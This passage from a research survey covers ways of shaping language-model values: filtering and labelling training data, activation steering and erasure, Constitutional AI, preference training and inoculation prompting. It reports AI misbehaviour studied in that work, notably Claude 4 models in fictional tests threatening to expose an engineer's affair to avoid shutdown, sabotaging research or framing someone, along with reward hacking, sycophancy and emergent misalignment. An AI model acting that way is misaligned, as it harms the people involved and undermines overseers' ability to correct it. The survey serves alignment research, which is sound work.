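A model that starts earlier also reads more of the new material in total, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate timing. Still, quantity alone can't explain why the models that started in the middle were often safer than those that started earliest and read the most. General ability changed little, with average scores ranging from 35.6% to 37.2% and the earliest start scoring highest.

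### Choosing what to do with undesirable text

Filtering works well for knowledge that is precise, rare and unnecessary for the model's legitimate work, such as instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure. It works poorly for contempt or dishonesty, because a model needs to recognise them and can learn them from text that no filter would catch. A developer who plans to release a base model has a stronger reason to remove toxic writing, since the benefits of toxic data in the 4chan experiment appeared only after steering or further training.

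Labels suit text that a model should understand but not imitate, provided the developer controls how people use the model. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the program that discards dangerous drafts, or start a prompt with the label for toxic text to make the model produce it. An explanation written into the passage is harder to remove than a label, because the model learns it together with the content.

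Counterexamples are the better choice when the problem is what a character tends to do. To make an assistant less like the swindler, a developer could add stories in which an adviser sees how easily he could cheat a client and explains why he won't. These stories contain the same knowledge of fraud as the crime novel, but the character who has it refuses to use it to cheat. The published evidence covers only documents about AI systems, so it may not extend to stories about other characters. In the closest attempt to replace facts this way, O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to their filtered data and found no clear benefit.

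If developers are wrong about which values are undesirable, filtering does more lasting damage than adding labels or counterexamples. For example, a developer in 1958 who considered approval of interracial marriage undesirable might have removed every letter defending it. The model would then have lacked the arguments that could show the developer was wrong. Wrong labels or counterexamples would also have taught the model something false, but the letters would have remained in the training data, and later training could have used them.

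## Editing value directions while the model runs

While a model runs, a developer can erase a value direction from its activations by ablation or shift the activations along that direction by steering. These edits don't change the model's parameters and last only as long as the program applies them. This makes them easier to undo than a pretraining filter, which can be undone only by training the model again.

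In the two-dimensional example, ablation leaves no difference between kind and unkind texts along the kindness direction. Steering with strength 3 moves their averages from (3, 1) and (−1, 1) to (6, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are still 4 apart, so a probe could separate the texts as well as before if its cut-off also moved up by 3.

The model's later layers, however, still use the old cut-off of 1, the midpoint between the two original averages. After steering, the average unkind text scores 2, so it falls on the kind side. Steering therefore keeps the information that distinguishes cruelty from kindness, but it can make the model mistake one for the other. This may be why steering in the BACH-V experiments changed which stories the models linked to a value as well as what they decided.

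### What erasure guarantees

Researchers first tried erasure on word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used word pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction. They removed it from words that should be neutral, such as most job titles, but kept it in words like "grandmother", whose meaning includes gender.

Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that the edit removed the direction researchers used to measure the bias, but much of the bias was still recoverable. Words with similar stereotypes remained close together, so a program could infer a word's old gender association from its neighbours. For example, "nurse" could be equally close to "she" and "he" but still lie near "receptionist".

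LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, mathematically guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept. It edits the activations so that their average is the same for texts with the concept and texts without it, and chooses the edit that changes the activations least. Ablating the direction between the two original averages also makes them equal, but usually changes the activations more.

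The guarantee covers any loss (the penalty for wrong or overconfident answers) that is convex in the classifier's score, including the usual one for training probes. Convexity means that replacing all the scores in a group with their average never raises the group's average loss. After LEACE, any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. So a classifier that ignores the activation and always gives that average score does at least as well as the linear classifier.

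This guarantee has several gaps. One is that a low loss is not the same as a high accuracy. Suppose three kind texts score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three unkind texts score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, but labelling positive scores kind and negative scores unkind is still right for four of the six texts.

A nonlinear classifier may do even better. If the kind texts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the unkind ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0). Multiplying each text's two numbers gives 1 for every kind text and −1 for every unkind one. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to recover a concept in a similar way. The guarantee also applies only to the layer and the texts used to compute the edit, and new texts may have different averages.

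LEACE doesn't pass the REMOVABLE test, because a disposition can survive without leaving a linear trace. It also conflicts with the READABLE test, because the better it works, the less a linear probe can read. Erasure suits information that a model should not use at all, such as an applicant's gender in a hiring decision, but it is a poor fit for cruelty, which a model has to recognise in order to avoid.

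### ConVA and the smallest sufficient push

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ConVA, a steering method that pushes a model towards one of Schwartz's ten basic values. It uses a classifier to push the model only as far as necessary.

The researchers first had to find a direction that represented the value itself and not unrelated topics. When they simply asked GPT-4o for sentences that support or oppose security, the supportive ones often mentioned online, digital or financial matters. Only 3 of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both, so a direction computed from these sentences would partly represent computer security.

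They then had GPT-4o write each supportive sentence followed by a counterpart with the same setting and grammar but the opposite value. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying programme so that students can learn without fear, and in the counterpart decides against it because students should learn to handle conflicts themselves. Each counterpart had to justify the character's choice, which helps keep the direction from merely separating praise from blame. The number of shared frequent words rose from 3 to 17.

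For each value, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of 100 such pairs. It estimates the probability that an activation h expresses the value:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The value direction is v = w / |w|. When the model answers a question, ConVA works as follows.

1. A separate, smaller model reads the question and estimates whether it involves the value. If the estimate is too low, ConVA does nothing. This is the gate.
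2. If the gate is open, ConVA checks whether P(h) has reached a target P₀, which was between 88% and 97.5% for Llama 2 7B.
3. If not, it adds just enough of v to reach the target:

ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · h − b) / |w|

It repeats the last two steps in every layer where the classifier is accurate enough, except the last five. Those layers seem mainly to arrange the wording, and steering them made the text less fluent.

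In the kindness example, let w = (2, 0), b = −2 and P₀ = 95%.

| Activation | P(h) before | Amount added | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 98% | 0 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 3) | 88% | 0.47 | (2.47, 3) |
| (−1, 1) | 2% | 3.47 | (2.47, 1) |

The last two activations end up with the same score along v, although one was fairly kind and the other clearly unkind. An ordinary push would have kept their scores 3 apart. ConVA moves every activation below the target to the same score, so it erases part of the distinction it acts on. Other directions may still carry the difference, but the smallest sufficient push does not necessarily preserve the most knowledge.

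ConVA also steers every position in the text, so it changes how the model processes the question as well as how it generates the answer. If a user pastes in a scammer's letter and asks whether to trust the sender, steering towards benevolence might make the model interpret the letter as more well-meaning than it is. Steering only the positions in the answer might avoid this.

### Control and general ability under ConVA

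The researchers tested each value on 100 questions that offered a choice between acting on the value and acting against it. On Llama 2 7B, ConVA's success rate was on average 29.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of the other methods, and for every value at least 97% of its answers were fluent. The researchers also had three people judge answers to 100 of the questions.

| Method | Answers that put the value first | Fluent answers |
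|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Push of fixed strength | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The ranges show the differences between the three judges. ConVA also had the highest success rate for most values on eight other models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All the methods, including ConVA, worked less well for the value "power".

Jin and colleagues tested how steering affected general ability using four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge: jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics. Llama 2 7B scored 47.6% without steering. With ConVA but no gate, it scored 27.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With the gate, it scored 45.5%.

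The gate protects these scores by keeping ConVA off for most of the questions, but it doesn't make steering less harmful when ConVA is on. Someone who asks whether to lend their savings to a friend needs the model to understand both loans and loyalty, and such a question might activate ConVA. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy on such questions, so the small loss on MMLU may understate how much steering reduces accuracy.

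ConVA's success rate also stayed about as high when a prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the value. This is useful if a user is trying to talk an assistant out of its values. But a model that stays benevolent whatever the prompt says may be unable to write a convincing swindler for a novelist, and the study did not test this.

The directions also overlap. In the middle of Llama 2 7B, the directions for security and self-direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51, although Schwartz's theory treats the two values as conflicting. Pushing the model towards security would therefore also raise its score for self-direction. Abootorabi and colleagues avoided such general overlap by subtracting the average of all their directions, which ConVA does not do.

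### A gate for Chinese social values

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues described a simpler gated method for steering models towards twelve Chinese social values, including harmony, the rule of law, patriotism and friendliness. They compute each direction as the difference between two averages and steer only the half of the layers where those averages are furthest apart. In those layers, they add the direction whenever the activation's cosine similarity to it is above 0.1.

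This gate needs no second model, but it may confuse text that is unrelated to a value with text that goes against it. The direction runs from actions that violate the value to actions that uphold it, so both kinds of text can have a low similarity to the direction. The gate may therefore stay closed when the text goes against the value, which is when a push is most needed.

The choice of layers made a large difference. On Qwen3-8B, steering the selected half of the layers raised the model's support for the values by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale, while steering a random half raised it by only 0.5. Steering every layer lowered it by 5 points and made the writing much more repetitive. Support also dropped sharply when the steering strength went above 1, so the method works only within a narrow range.

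The side effects on general knowledge were small. Qwen3-8B's scores on MMLU fell 0.3 points in science and technology and 0.5 in humanities, and rose slightly in other subjects. With a method that steered using features from a sparse autoencoder, scores fell between 5 and 7 points. The two studies used different models and different parts of MMLU, so these results don't show which gate is better, although they look better than ConVA's.

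The researchers also measured how much a model's values depend on the language of the question. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would help the economy but could damage wildlife habitats. Mistral 7B rated, from 0 to 4, how closely approving the resorts in the name of local freedom matched its own choice. It answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

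Steering reduced some of these differences. Mistral's average support for the twelve values rose from 63.6 to 83.4 in Chinese but only from 91.4 to 93.2 in Russian, where there was little room to improve. Across four models and four languages, the average gain was 5.9 points. Qwen2.5 32B, the largest model tested, had the smallest average gain.

In a separate test, directions computed from Chinese texts also increased support in all five other languages. This suggests that a model can represent a value similarly across languages even when its choices differ. But the undesirable option in these dilemmas usually favours short-term or personal gain, so a general direction for unselfish behaviour might transfer just as well. Comparing each direction's effect on its own value with its effect on the other eleven values would help distinguish these explanations.

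The method of measurement also affects how strongly a model seems to hold the values. Before steering, Qwen3-8B gave the desired actions an average rating of 89 out of 100 in Chinese, but when it had to choose between a desired action and the alternative, it gave the desired one a probability of only about 63%. Each rating covers one action in isolation, so a model can rate the desired action highly and the alternative almost as highly. Steering raised the probability of choosing the desired action by 5.6 percentage points in Chinese and by up to 9.3 in the other languages tested.

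Some of the effect carried over to other tests. The steered model gave less harmful answers in all four selected categories of FLAMES, a Chinese safety test with open-ended questions. On an English dataset about values, its accuracy improved for five of seven values and fell slightly for democracy.

The twelve values can also conflict. Steering towards freedom would make the governor more likely to approve the resorts, while steering towards harmony, which the researchers define to include harmony with nature, might make approval less likely.

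### Predicting side effects with a causal graph

Steering towards one value can change others, as Abootorabi and colleagues also found. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these changes with a causal graph. In such a graph, an arrow from resilience to positive coping means that changing resilience should also change positive coping.

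They studied 17 values in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, as follows.

1. They gave each model 100 roles, such as an energy manager called Molly Lopez, and also tested it with no role.
2. For each role, they strengthened one of 25 sparse autoencoder features at a time by a factor of 100, but only at the words "your values" in the prompt.
3. The model answered yes-or-no questions about each value, which gave 2,525 sets of scores.
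4. An algorithm removed the link between two values if their scores were statistically independent once it had taken other values into account. It then used the remaining pattern to decide which way the arrows point.

They tested the graph on 25 new roles and new questions. When steering changed one value, they checked whether the values that followed it in the graph also changed. The table compares these with the values that the graph did not predict would change.

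| Model and method | Expected changes that occurred | Other values that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% |

With features, the graph clearly helps predict which values change in Llama, but in Gemma a value was almost equally likely to change whether or not the graph predicted it. The rates in the last column are high partly because any difference in a value's average score counts as a change, even if the model answered only one question differently.

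The graph did better than one GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory, whose predicted changes occurred only 43–51% of the time. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' values are structured differently from people's. But GPT-4o's graph is a poor proxy for the structure of human values, since nobody measured how changing one value affects another in people.

The arrows may not always represent causes either, because a role can change several values at once. For example, a model playing a nurse may express more empathy and more concern for order without either value affecting the other. Algorithms of this kind normally assume that nothing outside the graph affects two of its values together, but the roles and features do.

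Steering with a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, whereas steering with a single feature changed 4.3 and 4.2. A developer could therefore use a feature to make a narrower edit and the graph to guess what else might change, though the graph itself doesn't reduce the side effects.

Features are not completely reliable, since about one in five of the answers that a feature changed moved in the opposite direction from the rest. Features also did not consistently work better than telling the model directly to value or reject something. In Gemma, they were better at strengthening values but worse at weakening them, and in Llama the reverse was true.

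### Turning an undesirable value down

ConVA and the Chinese study both push models towards values that the researchers want. A developer who wants less contempt has to weaken a value, which may be harder. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions on ten models and 32 values, mainly by prompting each model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something.

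Some values, such as conformity, barely moved in either direction. Hedonism rose when models were prompted to show more of it, but was hard to lower. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed close to their usual level of benevolence even when told to reject it strongly, while Grok 4 and Gemma 3 were among the models that moved far from theirs. Developers would probably want an assistant's benevolence to be as stable as it was in Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet. But if a model could be steered away from contempt as easily as Grok 4 was steered away from benevolence, it might also be easy to steer back to contempt.

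When the researchers set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. Negative targets mostly weakened a value and rarely reversed it. A developer might therefore reduce contempt more effectively by strengthening a value that conflicts with it, such as concern for everyone's welfare, than by pushing contempt down directly. The developer also wouldn't need to define contempt precisely. However, the experiment used prompts, and changes to activations may combine differently.

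Kim and colleagues also tried steering with activations and report that it gave limited control. ConVA's high success rates come from a less strict test. Its judges only had to say whether an answer put the value first, while Kim and colleagues wanted models to express a value at a chosen strength. It may be much easier to make a model put a value first than to control how strongly the model expresses it, which would help explain why the results differ.

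### What the researchers tested

The three methods that steer activations all change behaviour, but the studies leave much of the case for separation untested.

| Test | ConVA | Chinese social values | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| READABLE | Classifiers had to exceed about 90% accuracy in the layers used | Directions identified the desired action 84% of the time | Not tested |
| ADJUSTABLE | Choices changed, but no test of moral judgement during steering | Choices changed, but no test of moral judgement during steering | Answers changed, but no test of moral judgement or general ability |
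| REMOVABLE | Opposing prompts tested only with steering on | Not tested | Not tested |
| DURABLE | No test after further training | Worked in other languages and on other datasets, but no test after further training | Worked with new roles and questions, but no test after further training |

ADJUSTABLE doesn't test whether a steered model keeps its knowledge of human values, but this would be fairly easy to check. Researchers could steer a model towards benevolence, ask it to rate acts from kind to cruel, and compare its ratings with people's. They should include borderline cases, such as a cutting joke between friends, because a model may still recognise murder as cruel after it has lost finer distinctions. They could also ask it to write a swindler and a detective as characters. If the swindler became gentle, the steering would have changed more than the assistant's own behaviour.

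No edit of this kind can pass REMOVABLE on its own, because the parameters that produce the undesirable behaviour remain in the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep the edit on for every user, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the edit.

A developer can build a constant push into the model by adding it to the parameters, since many layers can already add a fixed list of numbers to their output. A gated push is harder to build in because it depends on the question. Later training could remove even a built-in push, because it adjusts the same parameters. Developers can also apply an edit during training to stop a bad trait from forming, as Nadaf did with the directions for a reckless speaker.

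## Training the model to use its knowledge of good and bad

Developers can also train the model instead of editing its activations while it runs, but they then need a way to decide which answers the training should favour. The model can make many of these decisions itself. If it can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, a developer can have it write answers and judge them, then train it on those judgements. This applies Barnett's idea of using a language model as a function that rates outcomes.

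The method works only if the model judges better than it behaves, as some models do. For example, the post-trained OLMo-3 7B judged that Dana should enter the true waiting time, but often entered the false one when told to act as her. Training can narrow such a gap, but it can't correct a mistaken value that also affects the model's judgments, because the model would then judge the mistaken behavior to be good.

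### From self-diagnosis to a written constitution

In 2021, Schick, Udupa and Schütze tested whether language models could recognise faults in text, an ability they called self-diagnosis. They showed a model a passage, asked a question such as whether the passage contained a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Larger models did better.

The researchers then used this knowledge to change what the model wrote. For each possible next word, their program calculates the ordinary probability p. It also calculates q, the probability the word would have if an introduction announced that the text contained a threat. If q is higher than p, the program multiplies p by

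e^(−λ(q − p))

where λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 10, a word with p = 20% and q = 50% keeps only about 5% of its probability before rescaling. As with steering, the parameters stay the same and the effect ends when the program stops.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) changed the model's parameters but took the judgements about good and bad from people. They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down how the model should treat each one. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions. For example, the writer answered "What makes a person beautiful?" by explaining that standards of beauty differ between people, cultures and generations. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects such as science and government policy, and only ten were on topics the model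 had handled badly.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on these answers. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, found that the fine-tuned models' answers to new questions fitted the chosen positions better. The improvement was largest in the biggest model, with 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia also reduced toxicity, but by less, so the quality of the writing in the training data doesn't alone explain the result.

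Eighty answers are too few to teach a model what fairness is, so they probably taught it which parts of its existing knowledge to use. That would also explain why the largest model improved the most. But the training replaced some stereotypes with others. In the models' descriptions of women, "Independent" and "Tomboy" replaced slurs and anatomical words, and in their descriptions of Jewish people, "Intelligence" replaced derogatory words.

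In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that combines self-judgement with training. People write a list of principles, called the constitution, and the model applies them, for example when a user asks for a phone script that would persuade a widow to transfer her savings to him.

1. **Draft:** A model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, writes the script.
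2. **Critique:** The program picks a principle and asks the model how its answer is harmful or illegal. The model replies that the script would help someone steal from a vulnerable person.
3. **Revision:** The program asks for a better answer. The model now declines to write the script and offers to explain how families can recognise such calls. The program can repeat the last two steps with other principles.
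4. **Fine-tuning:** Developers train a model on the original request and the final revision, so that it learns to give the better answer at once.
5. **Preference:** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request. One refuses curtly, while the other refuses and offers to explain the fraud. A model reads a principle and gives the second answer, say, an 80% chance of being better.
6. **Reinforcement learning:** Training continues as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that these preferences replace the annotators' rankings.

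The critique and preference steps use the model's knowledge of human values, and the two training steps are meant to turn that knowledge into values the model holds. People still wrote the principles, and the model still learned what counts as helpful from human judgements.

### How Anthropic used the method in 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) is Anthropic's detailed account of a later version, which was meant to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models. In some fictional tests, the model worked as an autonomous agent at a company, learned that an engineer was about to shut it down, and sometimes threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Other tests gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

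The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. They then kept the scenarios but had the assistant explain its ethical reasoning more fully. Finally, they tried examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

| Training examples | Misaligned behaviour |
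|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Same kind of scenario, with fuller ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of those, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

In the rewriting step, Claude read each piece of advice beside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better. This is the revision step of Constitutional AI, and without it the training barely helped. This doesn't prove that moral judgement made the difference, since a second draft may also be clearer or more thorough. Rewriting the advice without the constitution would help separate these explanations.

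Training on the advice also improved Claude's behaviour on a broader set of automated tests more than training on the scenarios did. The broader tests matter because training on examples that resemble a test can raise a model's score without improving its behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

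The judge's quality also limited the results. When the researchers selected training answers with the preference model they used for reinforcement learning, the results were worse than with a language model that simply checked for bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poor at judging what an agent should do in these scenarios.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, much as Tice and colleagues had done. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording.

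Yet the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore know in detail which values its developers want Claude to have without consistently presenting them as its own.

### When a model learns from its own mistakes

Training on a model's own outputs can also strengthen its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar answers across related questions or repeated attempts. These methods need few or no human labels. Africa and Mani applied seven of them to 108 open models that they had deliberately given bad habits.

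The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) and emergent misalignment, but it increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model that usually flatters its users can become more consistent by always flattering them. However, Africa and Mani suspect that the increase comes mainly from how producing the labels changes the mix of training text, and less from the rule for choosing among answers.

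Constitutional AI partly protects against this, because its written principles give the model a standard other than its own tendencies. But the model still interprets those principles, so a sycophantic model might rate flattery as kind.

### Whether preference training removes or suppresses

The formula behind direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows why training can leave an old disposition in place. For each pair of answers, DPO reduces the loss

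L = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). P is the preferred answer's probability divided by its probability before training, N is the same ratio for the other answer, and β is a constant. At the start, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β = 1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss to 0.22. Halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth gives exactly the same loss, since only the ratio P/N matters.

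The formula refers only to the probabilities of answers, so a model can satisfy it by losing whatever produces toxic text or by learning not to use it.

Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined whether DPO removes the parts of a small model, GPT-2 medium, that promote toxic words or only bypasses them. They located these parts and compared them before and after training. The parts had hardly changed, but the model's activations had shifted so that it used them less often. Because the parts were still there, the toxic behaviour could return.

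*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* attributes the improvement to less activity in a few toxic neurons, among the many small units that make up much of a network. A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), examines four models, including GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1 8B, and finds this explanation incomplete because toxicity isn't confined to so few neurons. This objection concerns where the change happens and doesn't imply that DPO erases what the model learned about toxicity.

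*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) accepts that DPO leaves this knowledge in place and proposes to remove it. It trains the model until a classifier can no longer distinguish, token by token, the activations of toxic continuations from those of harmless ones. This method aims at REMOVABLE but, like LEACE, conflicts with READABLE.

As with the partisan direction in Tam's study, the surviving toxic parts may reflect only knowledge. A better test is to remove the disposition and see whether the knowledge remains. Nadaf tried this in Qwen2.5 14B, finding directions for a lasting harmful disposition and for the ability to depict a bad author. Nadaf then removed the overlap with the ability direction from the disposition direction and ablated the remainder. If the two were separable, misaligned behaviour should have fallen much more than the ability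 to depict a bad author. Instead, the ability fell slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

Three ways of editing the parameters after training also left the disposition in place, and ablation while the model ran removed only about a third of it. For the crime novel, edits that made the assistant less like the swindler would also make it worse at writing him. Nadaf tested one model and one way of finding directions, so the method may have missed a cleaner separation.

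Blocking a disposition before it forms works better at first. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers penalised a model during harmful fine-tuning for using internal features linked to misalignment. The model remained well behaved after one pass through the training data, but misalignment gradually came back with more passes. The researchers found new features in the same layer that could produce it, and blocking these along with the old ones kept misalignment lower.

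A single test after training can't show whether a suppressed behaviour will return later. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes three measurements: how much of the behaviour disappears immediately, how much returns after further training, and how well the model keeps its general abilities. The further training includes ordinary training in reasoning, because developers can bring the behaviour back unintentionally.

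Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their improvements survived later training. They trained versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and those previously trained on the constitution stayed ahead. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. Long training on programming or business tasks, where cheating may be rewarded, would be a harder test of DURABLE.

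### How post-training changed Olmo 3's values

Few developers publish enough to show which stage of training changes a model's values. The Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3, so *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) could follow the 7B model from pretraining to the finished assistant.

They used 43,960 queries, each of which sets two values against each other, from a total of 265. A language model compared every answer with examples and rated, from 0 to 6, how far it favoured each value. The value with the higher rating won that contest. The researchers then gave each value a score s so that the probability of value i beating value j is

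P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The base model ranked values such as luxury and sexual freedom highly, and readily complied with harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model ranked protective values such as sensitivity to trauma and suitability for a user's age higher. DPO lowered their ranking again. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

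A ranking shows which values gained on others, but not how dangerous the answers were. Two other sources measured that more directly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the share of unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives a safety score for WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The table covers the ordinary assistant version, and a higher number is better only in the last column.

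| Stage | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate | WildJailbreak safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | Not given |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 80.9 |
| After DPO | Higher | Higher | 72.5 |
| Finished model | 3.9% | 9.8% | 69.1 |

The finished model was less safe than the fine-tuned one on all three tests, though the gap varied and was under one percentage point on SORRY-Bench. The finished model was still much safer than the base model.

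DPO's effect depends on the pairs of answers used in training. It had made models pretrained on 4chan data less toxic, but the Olmo researchers traced one new fault, going along with a user's psychotic delusions, to pairs in which the preferred answer helped and the rejected one refused. In one dataset meant to teach safety, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but more harmful than what Olmo would have written anyway, and training on them made it less safe.

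Many of the 265 values rose and fell together, partly because of how the test measures them. The example answers that most favour a protective value are often refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to copy a book. A model that refuses more will therefore seem to hold many protective values more strongly. Among 12 leading models, the Claude models ranked values highly when the example answers for those values were often refusals, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked those values low.

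The researchers built a second test without refusals, and the protective values still tended to move together, though less closely. One direction in the model's activations also separated protective values from the rest, and another separated emotion from logic. Refusal is therefore only part of what these values share. If 20 values improve after training, the improvements may reflect a change in one general tendency rather than 20 separate changes.

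### Framing bad behaviour as requested

These methods all try to give a model good examples or correct its bad ones. Sometimes a developer needs to train on data that contains both a useful skill and a bad trait. In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the data unchanged but puts an instruction before it to show the bad trait. This is similar to Betley and colleagues' use of requests for insecure code for a computer security class.

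Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the idea on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction, the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

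They then tested three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced misalignment from all three. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow habit but mostly avoided the broader bad character.

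An instruction works only if it describes the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention them had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that describing the trait makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model in general.

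A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Let the strength of the trait be

s = a + (p + b) × i

where i is 1 when the instruction is present and 0 when it is absent. The number p is how strongly the instruction brings out the trait before training, while a and b start at 0 and change during training. Suppose training has to raise s to 1.

| Training | a after training | Trait without the instruction |
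|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Instruction with no initial effect, p = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction with a strong initial effect, p = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the last row, training only has to make up the missing 0.1 and splits it equally between a and b. The instruction therefore protects best when the untrained model already obeys it. This is a problem for developers because a model with good safety training may refuse to act maliciously when told to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the instructions it tested often failed to bring out harmful traits, probably for this reason.

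The method's main weakness is that the trait is still there at full strength when i = 1. A new situation that resembles the instruction might act like i = 0.6, which gives s = 0.62 in the calculation. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some later instructions brought misalignment back, including ones that didn't ask for it.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case, with training data that leads a model to identify itself as Hitler. Without inoculation, the model did so 31% of the time. With inoculation, it did so close to 100% of the time in some contexts, so the training had hidden the trait outside those contexts and strengthened it within them. Misaligned answers followed the same pattern much more weakly, reaching 13%. Results varied greatly between the two instructions tested, and the paper presents them as illustrations of what can happen.

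Other studies support the explanation that similar contexts act as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a context brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's activations on it are closer to those on the original instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the method earlier in training and replaces the ordinary instruction with an invented word. Cues resembling that word still raised misalignment, but only after the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, so the fine-tuning had created the link.

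Researchers have since reduced the leakage without eliminating it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a more selective version of the method in six experiments, with six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the bad trait. Average leakage was lower than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and clearly lower in 33. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of extra parameters and reports fewer unexpected triggers.

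Inoculation therefore separates a trait from the model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't remove the trait. This may be enough for a company that controls every instruction its model receives, but it offers much less protection when users can write their own.

### Training and its limits in autumn 2026

By August 2026, AI systems could do some of this training work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic and its collaborators had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and social bias, in small open models. An agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, read the scores and tried again.

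The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. About three quarters of their methods used text written by the model being trained, often sorted by simple rules. For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. This suggests that small models already contain much of what they need to behave better, and that training can bring it out.

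The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 safety researchers. But each proposal was tried only once, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead may be due to luck.

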